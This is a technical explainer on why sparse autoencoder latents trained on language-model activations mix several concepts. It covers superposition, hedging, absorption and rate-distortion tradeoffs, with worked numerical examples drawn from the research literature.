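# Polysemantic features in sparse autoencoders: why concepts stay mixed and how the mixing is measured

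## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it means for a latent to mix concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It re-expresses that activity through a long list of hidden units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers want each latent to stand for one concept, meaning one property that the larger network represents, such as "text in French". Much of the literature uses the word "feature" for both latents and concepts, which obscures the fact that the two often don't match and a single latent may carry several concepts.

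SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers adopted them because single neurons, the most obvious unit to study, had turned out to be hard to interpret.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces an activation vector (a list of numbers) for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept, so a researcher cannot read the vector as a checklist of concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to only one concept is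 called monosemantic. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition for calling a neuron polysemantic. Two distinct concepts must each drive the neuron to large values, and changing those values must affect the model's behaviour on both.

The usual explanation relies on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap.

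*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three concepts and a layer of two neurons. Each concept is represented by an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two. The arrows are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read how strongly a concept is present, we multiply the layer's activation by that concept's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results. The same calculation on any two different arrows gives −0.5, so the presence of one concept lowers the readings for the other two. Setting negative readings to zero, an operation called ReLU, can remove this effect.

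| Concepts present | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the reading is exact. When two are present, it gives the right pair but at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no method could tell the two cases apart. Superposition therefore works only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. Both neurons in the example are also polysemantic, because the first takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, and the second takes opposite values for B and C.

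Neither the linear representation hypothesis nor the superposition hypothesis is settled for large models. Barez and colleagues regard linear representation as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since they can arise in other ways. Shi and colleagues take two concept directions, each aligned with its own neuron, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, although the two directions remain perpendicular and so do not overlap.

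Bricken and colleagues found another way that neurons become polysemantic. They trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. An SAE can separate concepts whose directions overlap, but here the activation is identical for both concepts, so no analysis of the activations can tell them apart.

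### The equations and the loss

Let x be an activation vector with n numbers, and let the SAE have m latents, with m usually much larger than n. The number m is the dictionary size, or width. The SAE computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E is the encoder direction of one latent. The encoder multiplies it with x, adds a bias from b, and passes the result through a nonlinearity σ, which sets negative or small values to zero. What remains is z, the list of latent activations, and a latent fires when its entry in z is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of those columns plus a constant:

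x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

A latent thus has two directions, one that determines when it fires and one that it adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set the two equal. Bricken and colleagues let the SAE learn them separately, as later designs generally do, so what a latent adds to the reconstruction can differ from what it fires for.

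Training adjusts E, D and the biases to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a penalty S, weighted by λ, that grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly. For a given training method and dictionary size, the two terms trade off, because using fewer latents typically makes the reconstruction less accurate.

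In the example with three arrows, consider an SAE with three latents whose encoder and decoder directions are A, B and C, and whose biases are zero. It rebuilds (1, 0) perfectly with a single active latent. When A and B occur together, two latents fire at 0.5 each, so the SAE rebuilds half of the activation and the squared error is 0.25.

The loss has no term for concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, stresses that training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which does not guarantee that the latents recover the structure that produced the activations.

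The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. A count does not change when the weights change very slightly, so it gives ordinary gradient-based training nothing to work with. SAE designs get around this in different ways:

- L1 adds up the activations of all latents and penalises the sum, which pushes weak activations to zero but also shrinks the strong ones.
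- TopK keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps, over a batch of inputs, an average of k activations per input, so that one input may use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents by means of an approximate gradient.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs and also explains why researchers who use an L1 penalty usually hold the decoder columns at length one. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty by halving every latent activation and doubling every decoder column, which would leave the output unchanged and the latents no sparser.

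### The founding studies of 2023

Two studies applied SAEs to language models in the autumn of 2023 to try to undo superposition. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that each activation is a sparse combination of unknown concept directions, and wanted a latent for each direction. They trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and scored the latents by automated interpretation. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires, writes a description of the latent, and then uses that description to predict the latent's activations on other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

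By that measure, the latents were easier to interpret than single dimensions, random directions and the output of two standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4, independent component analysis, one of the two decompositions, did about as well as the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE brought little improvement. Scores also varied widely between latents, with the first five in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

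Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons in its middle layer and focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. One author rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, using examples from the full range of activation strengths. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a guess. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction.

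The gap between 0 and 12 is probably too wide to be explained by the use of a single rater, who was also an author. But both studies compared latents with neurons and other directions, not with the concepts in the network, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Bricken and colleagues also warned that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

### Four meanings of "mixed"

Later work found several kinds of mixing, and the word now covers at least four situations. A latent can be mixed in one of these ways without being mixed in the others.

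A latent can mix concepts when its decoder direction is a sum of several concept directions. For example, a latent might fire on every passage about the sea and only on those, but have a decoder direction that is "sea" plus a third of "ships". When the text describes an empty beach, the SAE then adds some "ships" to the reconstruction, which someone who read only the passages that activate the latent would not notice. Hedging, in which a latent takes in part of a correlated concept because the SAE has too few latents, produces mixtures like this. Measuring them directly requires knowing the true directions, so *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) starts from an artificial data source with known concepts and compares the learned latents with those.

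A latent may also fire in unrelated contexts, such as bread recipes and tennis scores. This is what mixing concepts means for neurons, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses the same sense when it defines a monosemantic latent as one that activates on a single coherent concept. One of the five latents in the sample from Cunningham and colleagues is a plausible real example. The language model described it as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns.

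How mixed a latent looks depends on which activations one counts. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 25% of the tokens where the latent was barely active and 98% of those where it was strongly active. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would therefore have concluded that the latent responds almost exclusively to Arabic script.

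Some latents represent a combination of concepts, which is called composition. Suppose a latent fires on questions in Spanish, and the SAE has no latent for questions in general and none for Spanish. The contexts are related, and the description "questions in Spanish" predicts them well, but the latent combines two independent concepts, and a search for a latent that represents either one alone will fail. Bricken and colleagues found something close to this in one of their larger dictionaries, where more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. It is harder to say whether those latents are mixed. The network may well treat "the" in a mathematical proof as a separate unit, since it predicts different words after it there.

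Lastly, a latent may not fire on some inputs that fit its description. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) documents such a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. This is called absorption, in which a specific latent takes over the direction of a general concept and the general latent stays silent on those inputs.

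Absorption also shows how the meanings can occur together. The general latent has the unexplained exception, and the latent for "short" has the summed decoder direction because it writes "short" and "starts with S" at once. Neither latent looks polysemantic when judged by the contexts in which it fires.

The most common way to inspect a latent is to read the texts on which it fires. This can show that the latent fires in unrelated contexts, but it gives no information about the decoder direction. It also misses the exceptions, where the latent should fire but doesn't, because those texts never appear in the list.

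### Broad concepts and ambiguous words

A latent that activates on varied texts may still represent a single broad concept. For example, one that fires on sharks, sparrows and beetles may stand for "animal". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats concepts as sets, so the set for "sparrow" lies inside the set for "animal", and it reserves the word polysemantic for a unit tied to several unrelated concepts. New examples can help distinguish a broad concept from a mixture. A latent for "animal" should also fire on newts, whereas one that mixes separate concepts for sharks, sparrows and beetles would not.

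There is no single right answer to how broad a latent should be. Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with a latent for tokens starting with a capital L and a separate latent for tokens starting with a small l. They did not consider this a defect, since either one latent or two may be more useful, depending on the purpose.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they use the word "bank" to show how words differ from concepts. The word can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the rest of the sentence, while the concept "financial institution" stays the same wherever it appears. A latent that fires on "bank" only in texts about money is therefore clean, even though the word is ambiguous. A latent that fires on both uses of "bank" may also be clean if it tracks the word itself, since representing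 words is useful to a network that processes text. A latent that fires on "lender" and "mortgage" and also on "shore" and "riverside" is suspicious, because the word "bank" cannot explain that pattern.

Even good data can leave it unclear whether a neuron or latent mixes concepts. Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron most similar to their Arabic-script latent and found one that responds to a mixture of languages other than English. They interpreted this as superposition, because a text is rarely in two languages at once, so the languages can share a neuron with little confusion. But the neuron could also represent the single broad concept "not English", and the list of texts fits both interpretations. To decide between them, we would need to know whether later parts of the network use the shared property or only the separate languages.

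A network may also use concepts that people have no names for. Barez and colleagues allow for units of information that are coherent and reusable inside a model but have no natural description in human terms. A latent for such a concept would look like a jumble to any reader, and a language model asked to describe it would probably give it a low score. So a poor description is a reason to suspect mixing, but it may equally reflect the limits of the person or model that wrote it.

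## Why the training objective can reward a mixed latent

An SAE that mixes concepts in its latents can have a lower training loss than an SAE of the same size with pure latents. Training then favours the mixed SAE, and a better optimiser finds it more reliably. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello work out when this happens, using an artificial data source with known concepts.

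### A score for mixing

In their model, a concept is either present or absent, and an activation is the sum of the directions v₁, v₂, …, vₙ of the concepts present. The authors treat an SAE as a way of sending a compressed message: a sender transmits the latent activations, and a receiver rebuilds the original activation with the decoder. Information theory calls the cost of such a message its rate and the error in the rebuilt version its distortion. For an SAE, the rate R is L0 and the distortion D is the reconstruction error. Neither one depends on whether the latents match the concepts, so the authors add a polysemanticity score:

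P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxₗ cos²(dᵢ, vₗ))

For each of the m latents, we find the concept with the closest direction, square the cosine between the two, and subtract the result from one. P is the average of these scores over all latents. If the concepts are perpendicular, a latent that mixes two of them equally has a cosine of 1/√2 with each and scores 0.5. An equal mixture of four concepts scores 0.75. A latent made of "sea" plus a third of "ships" scores 0.1.

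P measures only purity, so ten latents that all write the same concept get a perfect score of zero even if the SAE misses every other concept. The decoder score also misses exceptions in when a latent fires, so a joint version adds the same score computed on the encoder directions.

The paper then considers the lowest rate an SAE can reach while keeping distortion below D₀ and polysemanticity below P₀. Its monotonicity theorem shows that lowering P₀ can never lower this minimum rate. Likewise, at a fixed limit on the rate, lowering P₀ can never lower the minimum distortion. Both results hold because a stricter limit on P can remove SAEs from the candidates but cannot add any, so the best remaining candidate cannot be better than before.

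This holds for any data, but it is a weak result. The minimum may not change when purity increases, and the paper accepts that for some data it doesn't. The proof would also work with any other score in place of P, and the paper later uses the theorem to test benchmark metrics. Evidence of a tradeoff between purity and error comes from the paper's simulation, which trained TopK SAEs on 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space and penalised mixing with varying strength. At a given limit on active latents, the purer SAEs had larger errors.

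### What purity costs in a simplified model

To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The concept directions are perpendicular and have length one.
- The encoder and decoder biases are zero.
- In a monosemantic SAE, each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction.
- Each latent is a sum of whole concepts, so it writes all of a concept or none of it.

The third assumption is harmless, since the authors prove that it never makes the best monosemantic SAE worse. The first is the furthest from real networks, because it rules out superposition. The authors make it to separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of overlapping directions. Their simulation violated this assumption by putting 20 concepts in six dimensions, and it still showed the trade-off.

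Under these assumptions, the error on an input is a count. It is the number of concepts that are present but missing from the reconstruction, plus the number that the SAE writes although they are absent. For a monosemantic SAE that writes only concepts that are present, this gives a simple identity:

D + R = average number of concepts present

In a monosemantic SAE, each concept present either has an active latent, which adds one to the rate (the number of active latents), or is left out, which adds one to the error. Such an SAE can therefore reduce the error by one only by adding one to the rate. A latent that writes two concepts at once reduces the error by two for the same increase in rate when both concepts are present.

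### Three concepts and two latents

Suppose the data contain three concepts, ships (i), the sea (j) and the weather (k), and the SAE has two latents, which may both fire at once. A monosemantic SAE can represent only two of the concepts, and it has the lowest error when it omits the rarest, here ships. Another SAE could use one latent for the weather and a joint latent that writes ships and sea together when both are present. The table shows the error of each SAE for one choice of probabilities.

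| Concepts present | Probability | Error with latents for sea and weather | Error with joint latent and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| ships | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| sea | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| weather | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| ships, sea | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| ships, weather | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| sea, weather | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| ships, sea, weather | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| average | | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The two SAEs differ in four rows. The joint latent helps when ships and the sea occur together, which has a total probability of 0.13. It hurts when the sea occurs without ships, which has a total probability of 0.07. The mixed SAE therefore saves 0.06. If p(ij) is the probability that exactly i and j are present, and so on, the mixed SAE has the lower error exactly when

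p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j) + p(jk)

In words, mixing pays when more than half of the texts about the sea also mention ships. In the example, 65% of them do.

The mixed SAE is also sparser, with an average of 0.39 active latents per input against 0.46 for the monosemantic one. The monosemantic SAE's error and rate sum to the average number of concepts per input (0.18 + 0.46 = 0.64), as the identity requires. A monosemantic SAE would need a third latent to reduce its error to 0.12, and its rate would then be at least 0.64 − 0.12 = 0.52. The authors call this extra rate the rate tax.

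If only one latent may fire at a time, the training objective rewards mixing under a weaker condition, p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j). The condition is weaker because a monosemantic SAE can no longer represent both sea and weather when they occur together, so it loses its advantage on those texts. In the example, the saving from mixing rises from 0.06 to 0.08.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or the error requires different training data, not a new architecture or optimiser. This follows only for SAEs that are already the best possible at their size. A higher rate or error may also be worth accepting for less polysemanticity. In this example, a monosemantic SAE with three latents that may all fire would have no error and a rate of 0.64, which someone who wants to interpret the latents might accept.

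### Joint occurrence or correlation

Earlier studies attributed mixing to correlation, meaning that two concepts occur together more often than they would by chance. Mencattini and colleagues argue that the cause is joint occurrence itself, since their inequalities use raw probabilities without comparing them to chance. They state that the training objective can reward mixing when correlation is zero and can fail to reward it when correlation is strong.

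A mixed latent can lower the error when concepts are uncorrelated and raise it when they are strongly correlated. If three independent concepts are each present on 40% of inputs and only one latent may fire, then p(ij) + p(ijk) is 0.16 and p(j) is 0.144, so the mixed SAE has the lower error. Now suppose that 4% of texts mention ships, always together with the sea, and 10% mention the sea. The correlation is about 0.61, but only 40% of the texts about the sea mention ships, so the joint latent increases the error if both latents may fire.

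The first case depends on very common concepts. When both latents may fire, mixing requires that more than half of the inputs with j also contain i. A sparse concept i is present on fewer than half of all inputs, so it can meet this requirement only if it is positively correlated with j, although a positive correlation alone is not enough.

Both cases also depend on the simplifying assumptions. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 whenever the sea is present and writes "sea" plus an amount a of "ships", where a can take any value. If we ignore the weather and there is no decoder bias, the error is smallest when a equals the share of sea texts that mention ships. Requiring the latent to write each concept fully or not at all rounds this share to 0 or 1, which gives the threshold of one half. Without the rounding, the strongly correlated pair above mixes too, with a = 0.4.

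Most SAEs also have a decoder bias, and this changes the result again. The bias can supply the average amount of "ships" in texts without the sea, so the latent only has to write the difference:

a = Pr(ships | sea) − Pr(ships | no sea)

This is zero if the two concepts are independent and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Correlation therefore explains the mixing in a latent of this kind, and the argument for raw joint occurrence holds only if the bias is left out. Simulations in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) fit this formula. When the SAEs had slightly too few active latents, they mixed in positive amounts of correlated concepts and negative amounts of anti-correlated ones. The model with whole concepts cannot produce negative amounts.

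All of this concerns SAEs that have too few latents or can use too few of them at once. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents must satisfy at any local minimum of the loss with an L1 penalty, whatever the data. The analysis ignores the encoder's limits and lets the latent activations take whatever non-negative values minimize the loss. The conditions depend on which values each latent takes while another is inactive. Two latents can remain separate, even when they are highly correlated, if each still covers its full range of values while the other is inactive. But if one fires only when the other does, the pair is unstable unless both have the same direction. An SAE at a local minimum therefore cannot contain both a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs and a "labrador" latent. If it has no "labrador" latent, the "dog" latent must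 include part of the labrador direction.

Dorrell checked this on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text used in training. He found violations on French and German text and on computer code, many of them in pairs where one latent fired only when the other did, so the test can detect violations. Ordinary text contains many concepts that imply one another, so the training objective is probably the reason the latents don't include such pairs.

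### When an SAE with enough latents recovers the concepts

Several groups have looked for conditions under which an SAE with at least as many latents as concepts is guaranteed to find the concepts. Their theorems use different definitions of success and different assumptions about the data.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, require each latent's activation to equal the strength of its concept. They study SAEs without biases or a sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share their weights. For certain regular arrangements of the concept directions, they show that an SAE whose latents point exactly along those directions minimises the loss. Even so, its activations can be wrong. In the earlier example of three arrows at 120 degrees, concept strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce activations of 0.3, 0 and 0. The squared error in the concept strengths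 is 0.50, but the reconstruction error is only 0.03, because most of the errors cancel when the decoder adds the directions up. P would be zero here, even though the activations are wrong.

Their guarantee of full recovery has demanding conditions:

- The concepts occur independently of one another.
- No two concept directions have a positive overlap.
- The probability that any given concept is absent approaches one.

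In that limit, an input almost never contains more than one concept. Real activations are unlikely to come close to this. Cui and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per token when they trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M. The independence assumption also fails whenever one concept implies another. The condition on overlaps limits superposition, since a d-dimensional space has room for at most 2d directions without any positive overlap, or 1,536 concepts in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. Cui and colleagues' simulation, with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, exceeds its limit of 40. Its latents still became steadily purer as the concepts became sparser, so sparsity may reduce mixing even where the theorem does not apply. For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted training loss.

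Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, drop the assumption of independence and cover a wider family of methods. They assume linear representation with non-negative strengths, and that each of the n concepts is absent with probability at least S. They then replace the loss by a simpler one that considers only inputs with a single concept. They state the approximation for 1 − S ≤ 1/n and show that it is off by at most

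n²(1 − S)² × C

where C is the largest error on any input. But at 1 − S = 1/n this bound equals C and says nothing about the loss. It becomes informative only when an average input contains far fewer than one concept, which is hardly true of text.

Within this approximation, their results are mostly negative. The loss is zero whenever the SAE correctly rebuilds each concept on its own, and many SAEs that recover no concept can do that. For example, let A and B be two perpendicular concepts, and give an SAE three latents with directions (A + B)/√2, (A − B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. With ReLU and no biases, it rebuilds every combination of A and B exactly, although each latent is an equal mixture and P is 0.5. It uses two latents for A alone and one for A and B at equal strength, whereas a pure SAE uses one and two respectively. Both SAEs reconstruct the concepts exactly, so the choice between them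 depends on sparsity, which favours the mixed one if A and B occur together more often than apart.

Tang and colleagues also show that training can get stuck on mixed latents when a better solution exists. For example, one latent might fire for both A and B and write half of each, while a second latent never fires. Adjusting the encoder alone, within the range where the same latents fire, cannot reduce the loss, and neither can adjusting the decoder alone. They prove that points where training can get stuck in this way exist for every grouping of concepts into mixed latents that an encoder can produce. This cause of mixing differs from the trade-off above because here the loss favours the pure solution, so better optimisation would help.

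Their benchmark suggests that recovery can be much better than the theorems guarantee. It has 1,000 artificial concepts, each present on about 1% of inputs, so an average input contains about ten and lies well outside the range of the approximation. A TopK SAE with 16,000 latents still recovered 84.9% of the concepts, counting a concept as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. An SAE with ReLU and an L1 penalty recovered 0% on the same test, so recovery depended heavily on the training method. The data fitted the linear representation hypothesis exactly, which real activations may not.

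The most direct positive result comes from Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They first ask whether the data determine the concepts at all. They prove that they do, up to order, scale and the division of a concept into several similar ones, if four conditions hold:

- Each input contains at most a small, fixed number of concepts.
- Each concept is reasonably strong on average when it is present.
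- Any two concept directions are nearly perpendicular.
- For any two concepts, the share of one's occurrences that also contain the other is far below 1/√n.

The first three assumptions are plausible simplifications, though the number of concepts in a token may not be small. The fourth is much stricter than it looks, because its 1/√n limit on co-occurrence is about 6% with 256 concepts and 0.1% with a million. A parent and child concept always violate it, because every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of "starts with S". The limit also seems to matter in practice, since in a simulation with 256 concepts and 2,048 latents, the share of concepts recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n.

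The 1/√n limit applies to an SAE with ample latents, which can find the concepts below that limit. The threshold of one half in the three-concept example applies when an SAE has too few latents and gains by merging whole concepts above the threshold. Many pairs of concepts in real text probably fall between the two values, where neither result determines what happens.

Chen and colleagues then prove that a particular training method finds every concept. The method sets each latent's bias so that the latent fires on a chosen fraction of inputs. The proof also assumes that concept directions are random, concepts are about equally frequent, the bias lies within a certain range, latents learn independently, and there are very many latents. If each input contains three equally strong concepts and each latent fires on 1% of inputs, the proof requires roughly a million latents per concept. In simulations,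 a few per concept were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the assumption that latents learn independently. In real training, once one latent has learned a concept, the others are less likely to learn it again.

Language also fails to meet the condition that concepts be equally frequent. In most training data, for example, English text is far more common than Arabic script. When Chen and colleagues made half of their artificial concepts rarer than the rest, recovery with the basic method dropped markedly once the rare concepts were less than about 0.3 times as frequent as the others.

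### Whether repeated training gives the same latents

Nobody can check these guarantees directly on a language model, because its true concepts are unknown. But if training reliably recovered them, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points would agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use this as a minimum requirement. They prove that two SAEs will nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of their latents, under these conditions:

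- Both SAEs rebuild almost every input with a small error.
- The latents active on any two inputs, taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions.
- Each set of latents that fires together does so with sufficiently varied strengths.
- For every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other.

They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders paired with the same decoder directions can achieve the same reconstruction error while activating different latents on the same input.

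For Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per token, and matched the latents of each pair of SAEs. The matched decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.81. Of the latents active in either SAE on a given token, only about 40% were active in both. If there is a single correct set of concepts, at least one SAE in each pair must therefore be wrong about many of them. The first condition was not met, since the SAEs failed to reconstruct about 17% of the squared length of the activations. A version with a more powerful encoder reduced this to about 15% but agreed slightly less between runs, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to optimisation difficulties.

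Even if training runs agree on the latents, those latents could still be mixed. The last condition fails if the SAE has one latent that fires on all words starting with S and another for "short", because any two inputs that share the "short" latent also share the "starts with S" latent. With absorption, this obstacle goes away because the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", so two inputs can share the "short" latent alone. Every training run could then learn the same latent for "short", with "starts with S" mixed into its decoder direction.

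## Small dictionaries: one latent takes in parts of several concepts

An SAE with fewer latents than concepts cannot give every concept its own latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied how this shortage leads to hedging, in which a latent usually stands for one main concept but also contains smaller amounts of correlated ones. The joint latent for ships and sea in the earlier example differs because it contained both concepts in full.

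### Experiments with a single latent

Chanin and colleagues started with a one-latent SAE and data containing two concepts. The concepts' directions are perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, and each concept has strength 1 whenever it is present. The main concept is present in a quarter of inputs, and the experiments differ in how often the second concept accompanies it.

| Relation | Second concept, if main is present | Second concept, if main is absent | What the latent learned | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
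|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 20% | 20% | main concept only | not needed |
| parent and child | 20% | 0% | main plus part of the second | no |
| positively correlated | 20% | 10% | main plus part of the second | yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | main minus part of the second | no |

With independent concepts, the latent represented only one concept, but the second concept appeared in the decoder bias at a strength of 0.2, the share of inputs on which it is present. This strength minimizes the average squared error. A constant amount b of the concept leaves an error of b² on the 80% of inputs without it and (1 − b)² on the other 20%. The average is 0.16 at b = 0.2, compared with 0.20 at b = 0. Chanin and colleagues compare the bias to a latent that is always on, with every concept in the data as its child. This leak is less harmful than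 a mixed latent because researchers don't interpret the bias as a concept.

In the parent-child experiment, the latent's encoder and decoder directions each contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. The latent fires whenever the parent is present, so it has no unexplained exceptions, unlike the parent latent under absorption. But it fires more strongly when the child is also present, and it adds some of the child's direction to the reconstruction even when the child is absent. When the two concepts were only positively correlated and the penalty was weak, the latent took in slightly less of the second concept.

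The negative component fits the earlier formula for an SAE with a decoder bias. For example, if the main concept is "sea" and the second is "desert", which texts about the sea seldom mention, the latent's direction is "sea" minus a fraction of "desert".

To test whether the shortage of latents caused the mixing, Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent and left the data unchanged. The SAE then recovered both concepts perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even at the weak penalty that had produced hedging before. So correlation alone was not enough to cause this mixing in these examples.

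The effect also appears with more concepts. *Feature hedging: another way correlated features break SAEs* (2025), an earlier blog post on the same research, describes an SAE with five latents trained on 20 concepts. Five of the concepts were common and uncorrelated with one another, and each became the main part of one latent. The other 15 were each present on about 10% of inputs, and the latents contained small parts of all of them. When these rarer concepts were each present on about 15% of inputs, those parts were much larger.

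### The loss for a parent and a child

A small calculation shows why training prefers the mixture. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with its child on 10%, and the remaining inputs are empty. The SAE has one latent of length one, its encoder and decoder directions are the same (the weights are tied), and it has no biases. The only thing left to choose is the angle θ by which the latent leans from the parent towards the child:

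latent = cos θ · parent + sin θ · child

The latent's activation is the length of the input's projection onto this direction. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared error is the squared length of the input minus the squared activation.

- If the parent occurs alone, the activation is cos θ and the error is 1 − cos² θ = sin² θ.
- If both occur, the activation is cos θ + sin θ and the error is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ.

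The average error is therefore

0.3 sin² θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

Its slope is zero when 0.3 sin 2θ = 0.2 cos 2θ, or tan 2θ = 2/3, so θ is about 17 degrees.

| Concepts present | Probability | Error of the pure parent latent | Error of the leaning latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| parent | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
| parent and child | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The leaning latent has a small error on many inputs but avoids a large one on a few, which reduces the average error by 30%. Some leaning reduces the average error however rare the child is. Leaning by a small angle θ, in radians, adds about 0.3θ² to the average error and removes about 0.2θ. At θ = 0.01, the reduction is almost 70 times the increase. If p is the probability that the parent occurs alone and q the probability that both occur, the best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2q/p, so it is zero only if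 the child never occurs. The blog post reaches the same conclusion with an equivalent quadratic equation.

The formula also fits the parent-child experiment, although the SAE there had biases. The parent occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%, so the formula predicts 0.24 parts of the child for each part of the parent. Chanin and colleagues observed a quarter. They also looked at a child that accompanies its parent most of the time, with the parent alone on 10% of inputs and both together on 30%. The best angle is then about 40 degrees, which is close to an equal mixture, and it would be hard to say which concept the latent represents.

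This result depends on squaring the error. With the plain distance between input and reconstruction, the average error for angles up to 45 degrees is (p − q) sin θ + q cos θ. For p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, this is smallest at θ = 0, the pure parent. But if the child usually accompanies the parent, as with p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the equal mixture gives the smallest error even with the plain distance.

### What a stronger sparsity penalty can cure

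A stronger L1 penalty on the sum of the latent activations discourages the mixture only if the mixture makes the latent fire on additional inputs.

This happens with positively correlated concepts. In that experiment, the second concept occurred without the main one on 7.5% of inputs. A latent that includes part of the second concept also activates on these inputs, which increases the penalty. Chanin and colleagues found hedging with a penalty weight of 0.001 but not with 0.1.

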